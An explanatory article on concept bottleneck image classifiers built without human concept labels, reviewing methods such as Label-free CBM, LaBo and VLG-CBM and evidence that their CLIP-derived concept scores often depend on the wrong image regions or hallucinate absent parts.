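# Concept bottleneck models without concept labels: why their concept scores often come from the wrong image regions

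## What a concept bottleneck model promises, and what it means to look in the right place

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of concepts people can name, such as "black beak" or "striped wing", and then computes the class (a bird species, for example) from those scores alone. The scores therefore also serve as an explanation. If the model outputs "crow", a user can see which concepts scored high and how much each one contributed to that result.

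A standard CBM learns its concept scores from images that people have labelled for each concept. Since 2022, researchers have also built CBMs that don't need these labels and instead take the scores from large pretrained models that relate images to text. In these versions, a score often depends on the wrong part of the image. For example, the score for "pink mouth" may come from the pixels around an animal's eye. How far a user can still rely on such an explanation depends on how often and why this happens.

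### From image to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They credit the idea to older systems for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon beat on accuracy. In their model, a concept predictor *g* turns an image *x* into *k* numbers, one per concept, and a label predictor *f* turns those numbers into a class. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The *k* numbers are called a bottleneck because *f* receives no other information about the image.

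Training takes images that carry both a class label *y* and a concept label *c* for every concept. One can train *g* and *f* separately, or train *g* first and then fit *f* to its outputs, or train both at once. The last option minimises, over all training images,

L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σ_j L_C( g_j(x), c_j )

where the first term is the penalty for a wrong class, the sum adds a penalty for each wrong concept, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. With λ at zero only an ordinary classifier remains, and nothing ties the third number in the middle to "black beak" rather than to whatever else helps with the class.

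Koh and colleagues tried this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays graded for arthritis, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs. On the birds, the jointly trained model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for a comparable ordinary network. On the knees, the CBMs did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. The bird models got about 3% of concept labels wrong. That is good, but only about one label in ten is positive, so a model that marked every concept absent would get only about 10% wrong.

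### Reading the explanation off one image

When *f* is a single linear layer, as in the bird model, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Each concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight for that class, and the explanation is a list of these contributions. The example below uses invented numbers for a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, with three concepts and two candidate species. The concept scores are standardised, so 0 is the average over the training images and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

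| Concept | Score | Weight for woodpecker | Contribution | Weight for grosbeak | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 | −0.2 | −0.42 |
| rosy breast | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.32 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| black beak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | | 2.26 | | −1.19 |

The model predicts woodpecker mostly because of the red head, and the beak hardly matters. The missing rosy breast also raises the woodpecker score, since a negative concept score times a negative weight is positive.

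A real model gave much the same reading. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) show a woodpecker photograph for which "a red head" contributed most and "NOT a rosy breast" added to the total. Their bird model has 211 concepts instead of three, but they push most of the weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so a short bar chart can show the main contributions.

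The contributions, plus a constant for each class, add up exactly to the class score, whereas many other explanation methods only approximate the model they explain. But the sum starts from the concept scores and does not explain how the network computed those scores, including the 2.1 for "red head". Oikarinen and colleagues themselves call the part of the network that produces them "mostly a black box".

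### Correcting a score by hand

A CBM also allows intervention, in which a user replaces a predicted concept score with the correct value and the model recomputes the class. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray can set "bone spur" to zero and check whether the grade changes.

Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the true concept values. On the knee task, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3. On the bird task, *f* takes raw scores, which have no "true" value, so they set each concept's score to the 95th percentile of the values it took in training if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour concept. Later work, such as *A Closer Look at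 the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), deals with which concepts to correct first.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a one-step example on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their model classified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and gave the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70. When they set that score to 0, the predicted class changed to "strainer".

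Intervention can also make predictions worse. This happened, to a small degree, when Koh and colleagues copied the true concept values into a knee model trained with λ so low that its concept scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named for. Intervention also depends on a user noticing that a score looks wrong. If "black beak" scores high on a bird with a black beak, the user has no reason to correct it, even if the score came from another part of the image.

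### What the labels cost, and what "label-free" drops

Concept labels are expensive to collect. The bird dataset started with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million judgements. Each judgement came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and the labels were noisy. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, for example. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species.

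In medicine, people who can label the concepts are harder to find. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. A layperson can recognise some of them, such as a fracture or a support device, but others need a nurse or physician, and the rest need a radiologist. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that class labels are usually easier to get than concept labels.

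A label-free CBM is trained with class labels but without concept labels. The name comes from the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, and researchers now use it for a whole family of such models. A foundation model (a large network pretrained on very broad data) replaces the crowdworkers and supplies either the concept scores or the targets from which the CBM learns them. Often a language model also writes the list of concepts, and according to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the recent methods of this kind need only the class names to do it. Oikarinen and colleagues still fit the final layer to the known class of every training image, but they had no human record of which images show a red head, so they could not check the concept scores against one during training.

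### CLIP, feature maps and saliency maps

Most of this work uses OpenAI's CLIP as its foundation model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one to encode images and one to encode texts. Both produce vectors (embeddings) in the same space, so an image and a text can be compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In each batch of *N* pairs, training raised the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowered that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched ones.

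The CLIP score for "black beak" is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the photograph and the embedding of the words, which gives one number for the whole photograph. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to predict only which text as a whole goes with which image, a task they chose partly for efficiency.

Many label-free CBMs have a separate image network, the backbone, which turns pixels into features. Its last layers produce a feature map, a coarse grid laid over the image with a list of numbers in each cell. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. Its grid is 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The model averages the 49 cells into a single list, and a linear concept layer turns that list into concept scores. Averaging discards position, so a strong response in a cell over the tail raises the score for "black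 beak" exactly as much as the same response in a cell over the beak.

Working backwards from a score to the grid shows how much each cell contributed. A saliency map displays these contributions as a heat map over the photograph. The common method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which uses the last convolutional layers because they keep the spatial layout that later layers lose. The map is only as fine as the grid, which was 14 by 14 in the networks used in the paper.

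### The concept region

The right place to look for "black beak" is the beak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define the local region (or, more plainly, the concept region) for a given image and concept as a minimal set of input features that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. They require a concept score to depend only on that region, so changing pixels elsewhere should not change the score. In their example of a failure, a score for "red fruit" responds to the fruit bowl.

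Some concepts describe the whole image. The concept region of "indoor scene", for example, is every pixel, so a score for it cannot come from the wrong place. Raman and colleagues exclude such concepts for this reason. The problem affects only concepts about parts, objects and local markings, which are the ones that make an explanation of a bird or a skin lesion useful.

Red fruit often sits in bowls, so a predictor that uses the bowl may be right more often than one that ignores it. Raman and colleagues accept that such a predictor can be accurate, but argue that its score reflects a correlation in the data instead of the presence of the concept, and will change when the surroundings change. The user reads "red fruit" when the score means "the sort of picture that tends to have red fruit in it". This argument seems right for anyone who wants the score as an explanation, and less important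 for someone who only wants the class.

Raman and colleagues also distinguish the problem from leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names convey. A score can leak class information through tiny variations in its value while depending only on the beak. They don't treat the problem as just another case of spurious correlation either, because in their experiments models used irrelevant features even when the dataset contained no shortcut to learn.

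So we can ask three different questions about a concept and an image. Is the concept there? Is the model's score for it correct? Does the score come from the concept region?

People easily confuse these questions because the usual check, concept accuracy, only compares the score with a label. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the validation images share them. Their bird labels make even the first two questions hard to separate. Because of the majority vote, a photograph of a crow with its wings out of view is still labelled "black wings", so a model that scores the concept as present agrees with the label but not with what the photograph shows.

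They also ran an experiment that bears on the third question. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, and then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint CBM 48.2%, so the bottleneck helped. But the CBM's concept error was about 7%, against 3% for the CBM trained and tested on the original photographs. The comparison is rough because the two CBMs had different training images. Still, the background most likely affected some of the scores for wings and beaks, even though the model was trained with human concept labels.

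Without human labels, the saliency maps can look worse. Jeon and colleagues drew them for their own model and for earlier label-free ones. For the concept "barred black feather" on a bird, the earlier models' maps highlight areas unrelated to those feathers. For "pink mouth" on a hamster, Oikarinen and colleagues' model responds around the eye, as does VLG-CBM, a 2024 model that gets its concept labels from an object detector. The hamster does have a pink mouth, so a high score would pass a check of concept accuracy. The researchers picked these examples to make a point, but small parts do seem to be especially hard. The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* gives a bird's beak as an example of a concept that label-free models often miss.

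## How concept scores are obtained without human labels

To build a CBM without human concept labels, researchers need a list of concepts and a score for each concept on each image. A language model usually writes the list. The scores can come from CLIP, an object detector, or a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. Nearly all of these methods produce a single score per concept for the whole image, so the CBM gets no information about where in the image the concept is.

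### Asking a language model for concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues got their concepts from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They used three prompts for each class. One was "List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}:", with the class name in place of {class}. With the other two, they asked what usually appears near the class and which broader categories contain it.

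Each prompt also contained two worked examples, the same for every dataset, to show GPT-3 the format. The features prompt used a goldfish and a beer glass. When the class was "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank", among others. The researchers ran every prompt twice and pooled the results.

The prompt about things seen around a class is meant to add scenery to the bottleneck. For CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and automobile, the concept list included "a road", "a gas station" and "the sea". If the score for "a road" comes from the road, it comes from the right image region, even though a road is weak evidence for a car. For the bird dataset, the researchers used only the features prompt, so those concepts should mostly describe the birds. A bird concept that responds to the background is therefore a localisation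 failure, not a result of the prompt.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a model called LaBo from a much larger pool of text. They used five prompts to ask GPT-3 what each class looks like and to describe its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. They collected 500 sentences per class and used a smaller language model to cut them into short phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". They also removed class names from the phrases, to avoid circular explanations such as "this is a hen because it is a hen".

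GPT-3 sometimes described the wrong thing. For the flower "bishop of Llandaff", it described a bishop, so the researchers added the word "flower" to the prompt. Other phrases were true but described nothing visible in an image. The concepts with the largest weights for the tiger lily included its scientific name, and those for the Barberton daisy included the fact that it is named after a city. No part of a photograph can show whether such a concept is present, so it has no concept region. CLIP still returns a score for it, as it does for any text.

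Before language models became the usual source of concepts, researchers could look up related words in ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday terms. That works for "cat" but not for specialised names such as "Groove billed Ani". When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet on the bird dataset, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 2.2%.

### Filtering the list

The raw lists are long and repetitive, so Oikarinen and colleagues put them through five filters. The table shows this filtering for one CIFAR-10 list, which started with 177 concepts.

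| What the filter removes | Examples it removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Concepts with a text similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "a cat", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Concepts with a text similarity above 0.9 to another concept | "4 wheels" (duplicate of "four wheels") | 154 |
| Concepts whose five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
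| Concepts the trained concept layer fails to match | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The filter on CLIP scores is meant to remove concepts that don't appear in the training images, but it removed "legs" and "long legs" from the concept set for a dataset full of horses and deer. It measures how strongly CLIP matches the words to the images, not whether the images show the concept. The last filter has the same limitation because it compares the concept layer with CLIP's scores rather than with the photographs. None of the five filters tests whether a score comes from the right image region.

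The filters hardly affect accuracy (86.3% on CIFAR-10 with all of them, 86.6% with none). They are meant to make the explanations readable. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

Later work has reused this recipe with newer models. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to a dataset about pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. GPT-4o writes the concepts, and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, filters them. The paper limits concepts to 50 characters and removes any concept whose highest similarity to any training image is below 0.2. To create the labels, a clustering step splits each concept's CXR-CLIP similarity scores into two groups, "present" and "absent".

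LaBo chooses its concepts differently. For each class, a greedy search picks a set of concepts (50 by default) that does well on two measures added together. One is coverage, which is high when every candidate phrase is close in meaning to some phrase in the set. The other is discriminability, which is high when a concept's CLIP scores single out a few classes. To compute it, Yang and colleagues average the concept's CLIP score over the training images of each class, rescale these averages so that they sum to 1 across classes, and take

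D(c) = Σ_y s(y|c) · log s(y|c)

where s(y|c) is the rescaled average for class y. With only two classes, a concept split evenly between them gets 0.5 · log 0.5 twice, or −0.69. One split 0.9 to 0.1 gets −0.33, which is higher, so the search prefers it.

This rule favors a concept when CLIP's score for it tracks the class, regardless of which pixels the score depends on. If CLIP's score for "long hooked bill" rises on photographs of the open sea, and only seabirds appear in those photographs, the phrase will look highly discriminative.

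Yang and colleagues had annotators check 100 concepts from each of 11 datasets. For each concept, the annotators looked at the ten images to which CLIP gave the highest scores and selected those the concept described. On average they selected only 14.1%, compared with 22.5% for concepts picked at random from the candidates. The researchers suggest that their method of selecting concepts favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. Low image resolution and unfamiliar vocabulary also made the annotators' task harder, so the 14.1% probably understates how often CLIP was right, but it is still a poor result for scores that are supposed to measure the named concepts.

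### Using the CLIP score as it is

LaBo has the simplest concept predictor because it needs no further training. The concept score is CLIP's score for how well the photograph matches the phrase. Yang and colleagues train only the final layer, which learns how much each concept counts for each class. Its weights start out larger between a class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class.

With all the ImageNet training images, LaBo reached 84.0% accuracy, against 83.9% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image features. On birds it was slightly less accurate, at 81.9% against 84.5%. With a single training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% over the 11 datasets, against 51.7% for the linear classifier, because GPT-3's phrases make up for some of the missing images.

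CLIP's image encoder condenses the whole photograph into one vector before that vector is compared with any concept. CLIP's training alone determines whether the score for "black beak" depends on the beak's pixels, because LaBo has no step that could correct a score based on other parts of the image.

The post-hoc CBM, a slightly earlier and closely related method, converts an already trained network into a CBM (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022). It represents each concept as a direction in the network's feature space, and the score measures how far an image's features extend in that direction. One way to find the direction is to collect example images with and without the concept, which again requires concept labels. The alternative is to embed a text description of the concept with a multimodal model such as CLIP. The embedding of "black beak" then serves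 as the direction, and up to scaling, the score is again the similarity between an image vector and a text vector.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this shortcut works only if the network being converted is CLIP's own image encoder, because the embedding of a phrase has no meaning in another network's feature space. The post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts also lost accuracy, reaching 56.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against 70.1% for a linear classifier on the same features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid with an extra path from the image features straight to the class, which recovered nearly all of the loss (69.9%). But the hybrid no longer computes the class from the concept scores alone, so its list of contributions leaves out whatever went through the extra path, even if every concept score is right.

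### Training a concept layer to imitate CLIP

The Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues is for the many users who already have a classifier that works well on their own images and don't want to replace it with CLIP. It keeps the existing network as the backbone and trains a linear concept layer on top, with CLIP's scores as the targets. For the birds, the backbone was an 18-layer network trained to recognise the same 200 species.

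The procedure starts with a table of CLIP scores, with a row for each training image and a column for each concept. The concept layer has one neuron per concept, which also outputs a number for each image. Training adjusts the layer's weights until, for example, the outputs of the "black beak" neuron rise and fall with the scores in the "black beak" column. The backbone stays fixed.

To measure the agreement, the researchers use what they call cosine cubed similarity. For concept *i*, let *p* be the column of CLIP scores and *q* the neuron's outputs on the same images, each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

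sim(p, q) = (p³ · q³) / (‖p³‖ ‖q³‖)

where p³ means that every entry is cubed separately. The loss is minus the sum of these similarities over all concepts. A value of 1 is perfect agreement.

To see what the cubing does, suppose there are four photographs. CLIP's mean-centered scores for "black beak" are (2, 0, −1, −1), and the neuron's outputs are (1, 1, −1, −1). We can skip the rescaling step here because rescaling a list doesn't change its cosine with another list.

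- Plain cosine: (2 + 0 + 1 + 1) / (√6 · √4) = 4 / 4.90 ≈ 0.82
- Cubed cosine: (8 + 0 + 1 + 1) / (√66 · √4) = 10 / 16.25 ≈ 0.62

Both the neuron's outputs and CLIP's scores are low for the last two photographs. But the neuron gives similar outputs for the first two, while CLIP scores the first far above the rest and the second as average. Cubing turns CLIP's score of 2 for the first photograph into an 8, so this mismatch lowers the cubed measure more than the plain one. A neuron with outputs (3, −1, −1, −1), which responds only to the first photograph, would get 0.94 on the plain measure and 0.99 on the cubed one.

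Emphasizing high scores improved accuracy when Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on neurons whose meaning they already knew, the 1,000 class outputs of an ImageNet network. They matched each neuron to a class name using the ImageNet validation images. Cosine cubed similarity found the right name for 87% of the neurons, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity.

The calculation uses one number from CLIP and one from the neuron for each photograph, with no information about location in the image. If the neuron's output on the first photograph came from the tail instead of the beak, the similarity would still be 0.62. Cubing also gives the most influence to the photographs that CLIP scores highest, so if CLIP scored one of them highly because of the surroundings, training strongly pushes the neuron to reproduce that error.

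After training, the researchers drop every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cutoff they chose by hand for considering a neuron interpretable. A neuron that scored as well on held-out images as the one in the example would be kept, whichever part of the bird it responded to.

The resulting models were less accurate than the networks they started from, scoring 74.3% against 76.7% on birds and 72.0% against 76.1% on ImageNet. Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics card. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the method for subjects that CLIP handles well, but say it is better to use concept labels in fields such as medicine, where they exist.

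### Turning a detector's boxes into yes-or-no targets

An object detector seems a more promising source of concept labels because its output includes locations. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a phrase, draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase, and gives each box a confidence score. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) used one such detector, Grounding DINO, to label its training images.

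The detector searches each photograph for the concepts that a language model listed for its class. It returns boxes, each with coordinates, a confidence and the name of a concept. The method discards boxes with a confidence below 0.15 and drops any concept that never gets a box in the whole dataset. This removes many of the concepts that no photograph could show, such as "loud music", which appeared in an earlier model's list.

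Each concept then gets a 1 if at least one of its boxes remains after the confidence threshold is applied, and a 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector finds "black beak" on a photograph of a crow with confidence 0.41, "glossy wings" with 0.27 and "long tail" with 0.09 (these numbers are invented). The tail box falls below the threshold, so the target for the three concepts is (1, 1, 0). The target would be the same if the detector had drawn the "black beak" box around the bird's foot. The training set contains the photograph, this list and the class, but not the box coordinates.

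The concept layer learns from these targets with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, which compares each concept's predicted probability for the photograph with its target of 1 or 0. As in the Label-free CBM, the layer makes one prediction per concept for the whole image.

Srivastava and colleagues also use the boxes to add variety to the training data. They sometimes crop a photograph to a randomly chosen box and change the target to that box's concept. The layer might then receive only the beak, with "black beak" as the right answer. This provides crude information about location, since the background is gone and the layer must predict the concept from the beak. However, if every other concept in the target becomes 0, as the description suggests, a crop around the head trains the layer to treat "black beak" as absent even though the beak is clearly visible.

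Their test suggests that cropping contributes little to accuracy. On the birds, the model got 75.73% with no cropping, 75.83% when they cropped a fifth of the time and 72.29% when they always cropped. They don't report which rate they used for the main results. They also didn't measure whether cropping makes the concept scores depend more on the right image region, which it could do without changing accuracy.

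The detector looks only for the concepts listed for the photograph's own class, so the targets depend partly on the species and not only on what the photograph shows. If the language model listed "black beak" for another species but not for crows, every crow photograph gets a 0 for that concept, even when a black beak is clearly visible.

The detector also makes mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues compared its labels with the human ones in the bird dataset. It found 97% of the concepts that people had marked as present, but only 72% of its positive labels were right, averaged over concepts. These figures measure only whether a concept is present, so a box in the wrong place counts as correct if the concept is somewhere in the photograph.

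Srivastava and colleagues also tested the bird model on Waterbirds, a dataset of the same birds pasted onto other scenery. Accuracy fell to 69.8% for both VLG-CBM, from 75.8%, and the ordinary network, from 76.7%, so training on targets from a detector gave the classifier almost no extra protection against a change of background. The test measures species accuracy, not concept accuracy, and the two models share a backbone, so it is only indirect evidence about where the concept scores come from. The researchers suggest that future training could use segmentation maps, which outline each concept pixel by pixel.

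### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model can answer a question about a photograph, such as "Does this bird have a black beak?" A researcher can record "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and train a concept layer on the answers, just as with the detector's labels. These answers don't include the concept's location either. The researcher would have to ask for it and find a way to use it in training.

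Asking whether each concept appears in each image would take too many questions for a large dataset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and the Label-free CBM for it has 4,505 concepts, which makes some 5.8 billion pairs. CLIP avoids asking about each pair by encoding each image and each phrase once, then scoring each pair with a dot product of the two encodings.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses multimodal language models more sparingly. Its method first extracts concepts from the features a network has already learned, and the language model then summarises and scores them. To classify an image, the method still starts from one embedding of the whole image. It rebuilds this embedding as a combination of a few concepts, and a linear layer predicts the class from the result.

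### Doing without CLIP

All the models that copy CLIP's scores also copy its errors. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) removes CLIP and uses only an existing image classifier and a text encoder. It trains a small network to translate the classifier's image features into the text encoder's space, using the classifier's own output as the training signal. If the classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a goldfish, the translated features should be close to the embedding of "an image of a goldfish". The method doesn't need class labels or concept labels.

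Once the image features are translated, any word can be a concept. Sammani and colleagues take the 20,000 most common English words, remove those too close to the class names, and score each remaining word by its cosine similarity to the translated features. Instead of training a final layer, they set the weight between a concept and a class to the similarity between their texts. Translating the features lowered the accuracy of a standard 50-layer ImageNet network only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.8%.

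This removes CLIP's errors but may introduce others. The translation network learns only from class names, and "fins" can score high on a goldfish because the word lies near "goldfish" in the text encoder's space. "Fins" would probably score high even if the goldfish's fins were out of view. If so, the score reflects which words go with the predicted class more than what the photograph shows.

### The sparse final layer

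Whatever the source of the scores, the last step turns them into a class. The Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM both use a sparse linear layer for this, with most weights at exactly zero. To fit it, the researchers minimise

Σ_i L_CE( W·c(x_i) + b, y_i ) + λ · [ (1 − α) · ½‖W‖² + α · ‖W‖₁ ]

Here c(x_i) is the list of concept scores for image *i*, W holds the weights, b holds a constant for each class, and L_CE is the penalty for a wrong class. The part in square brackets, the elastic net, penalises large weights. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the absolute values dominate, which makes many weights exactly zero. This happens because a squared penalty pushes a weight less as it shrinks, while an absolute-value penalty pushes it equally hard until it reaches zero. Their ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero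 weights out of about 4.5 million.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that even 25 to 35 concepts per class is too many if the user sees only the top five. To test this on the bird models, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions changed. Predictions changed on 49% of the images for the Label-free CBM, 81% for LaBo, and 0.1% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use an average of five concepts per class. So a bar chart of five concepts can leave out much of what determined the predicted class, regardless of where the scores come from.

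They also prove that concepts don't need to mean anything for the classifier to work, which is more awkward for the whole approach. If the backbone produces *d* features and the concept layer has random weights and at least *d* outputs, the final layer can exactly match any linear classifier on the original features. The random layer only scrambles the features, and the final layer can unscramble them. With *k* random concepts and *k* smaller than *d*, their upper bound on the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1 − *k*/*d*.

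Using few concepts per class makes the unscrambling harder, but a random layer can still classify well. With five concepts per class on the birds, the random layer classified 68.9% of the images correctly, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 53.5% for the Label-free CBM. The backbone had already learned to recognise these 200 species, which surely helped the random layer. Even so, good class accuracy is no evidence that a score fits its concept's name, let alone that it comes from the right region.

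The table compares the models by where their scores come from and whether the location of a concept ever plays a part.

| Model | Source of the concept scores | What the researchers train | Is location used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo, Yang and colleagues | CLIP score of the image and the phrase | Final layer | No |
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CLIP image features measured along a text embedding | Final layer, plus an optional path around the concepts | No |
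| Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues | Concept layer that imitates CLIP scores | Concept layer, then sparse final layer | No |
| VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues | Concept layer that learns yes-or-no labels from a detector | Concept layer, then sparse final layer | Only to crop some training images; the targets contain none |
| *Concepts from Representations* | Image embedding rebuilt from a few concepts, which a multimodal language model summarises and scores | Final layer | No |
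| CLIP-free CBM, Sammani and colleagues | Similarity between translated image features and a word | Translation network | No |

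## Why CLIP scores a concept highly when it is absent or elsewhere

Errors in CLIP's scores can affect most label-free CBMs. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 recent concept-based models, 28 of which use CLIP, alone or with another model.

CLIP can give "long tail" a high score because the photograph shows a long-tailed species, even though the tail is out of view. This error is called concept hallucination. CLIP can also base a visible concept's high score mostly on pixels elsewhere, which is a localisation failure even though the score is correct. Both problems make sense given how OpenAI trained CLIP.

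### What the training rewards

In training, CLIP only had to tell each photograph's caption apart from the others in the batch. Suppose one caption is "an orchard oriole with a long tail" and the others describe a kitchen, a football match and a beach. CLIP can match the photograph to its caption using anything that distinguishes an oriole from those scenes. The tail would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "an orchard oriole with a short tail", and such near-copies are presumably rare.

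If people often mention the long tail when they caption photographs of orioles, CLIP can lower its training loss by moving all oriole photographs, including those where a branch hides the tail, closer to the words "long tail".

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, make a similar argument about attributes such as colours. They suggest that CLIP's training objective doesn't reward matching each colour to the right object. They also cite earlier findings that captions mention objects more often than attributes, and that a model can do well at CLIP's task while treating a caption as an unordered bag of words.

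### The same bird with the part out of view

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested for hallucination by comparing three groups of photographs. In one example, the groups were orchard orioles with a long tail visible, orchard orioles with no long tail visible, and least auklets, small seabirds that lack a long tail. They computed the average CLIP score for "long tail" in each group. If the score depended on the tail being visible, it would be high for the first group and low for the other two.

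They used ten such combinations of two classes and a concept from the bird dataset CUB, ten from ImageNet and nine from MonumAI, a set of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. One ImageNet combination was tiger cats, gondolas and "tail". For each combination, they drew ten random samples of images. The table shows the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities times 100.

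| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the part got the higher score. On the birds, the rate was 50%, the same as if the part had no effect on the score.

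On the bird photographs, the average score was about 2.9 points lower when the photograph showed another species, but 0.03 points higher when the part was not visible. The 0.03 difference is negligible because scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.7. On ImageNet, the average score was 4.4 points lower when the photograph showed another class and 0.17 points lower when the part was not visible. In these tests, the CLIP score for a part mostly measured whether the photograph showed the right kind of animal, object or building.

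The effect may not be quite this strong. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the photographs without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A close-up of an oriole's head leaves out the tail but fills the frame with the bird. A visible tail may therefore raise CLIP's score somewhat, with the close-ups offsetting the increase by raising the scores of photographs without a tail. A CBM would still get the wrong score, but partly because of the framing.

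The bird labels are also unreliable. CUB doesn't annotate where these concepts are, so the boxes came from Grounding DINO, the error-prone detector that VLG-CBM uses. Some concepts, such as "brown or grayish body" for the whip-poor-will, are rarely hidden in a photograph of the bird, so if the body has no box, the detector probably missed it. Mistakes like these mix the two groups and bring their averages closer together.

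The other two datasets have their own part annotations and show nearly the same pattern, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation. But nine or ten combinations per dataset are too few to tell whether a failure rate of 0.40 is really better than 0.50.

### Colours and shapes of parts

CLIP also has trouble telling what a part looks like when the part is in view. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the bird dataset. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of each species, such as "a bird with red wings", and each description had five false alternatives, such as green or purple wings. CLIP passed if it gave the true description the highest score of the six.

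CLIP passed 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. It did better on colours (38%) than on shapes (23%), and on beak shape it scored 15%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it picks the right species out of 200 about 63% of the time. A CBM is supposed to work out the species from the parts, but CLIP apparently recognises the species without getting the parts right.

Baron and colleagues also removed the species names from longer descriptions. With the largest standard CLIP model they tested, the name alone gave 62.6% accuracy and the name plus a description gave 64.0%. When they replaced the name with "bird" and kept the description, accuracy fell to 19.8%. With short descriptions of one part at a time, which are closest to the concepts in a CBM, it fell to 3.6%.

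The correct answers in the six-way test came from GPT-4's general knowledge of each species. Some photographs may show a female or young bird that looks different, so CLIP's real accuracy could be somewhat higher. GPT-4 with image input did much better than CLIP, with 72% on colours and 81% on shapes. But it had an advantage, because a GPT-4 model also wrote the answers, and GPT-4 with image input may have recognised the species and recalled what such birds look like.

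Colour can also cause CLIP to misidentify the object itself. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* reports that when a photograph shows a fruit in an unusual colour, CLIP often labels it as a different fruit that matches the colour.

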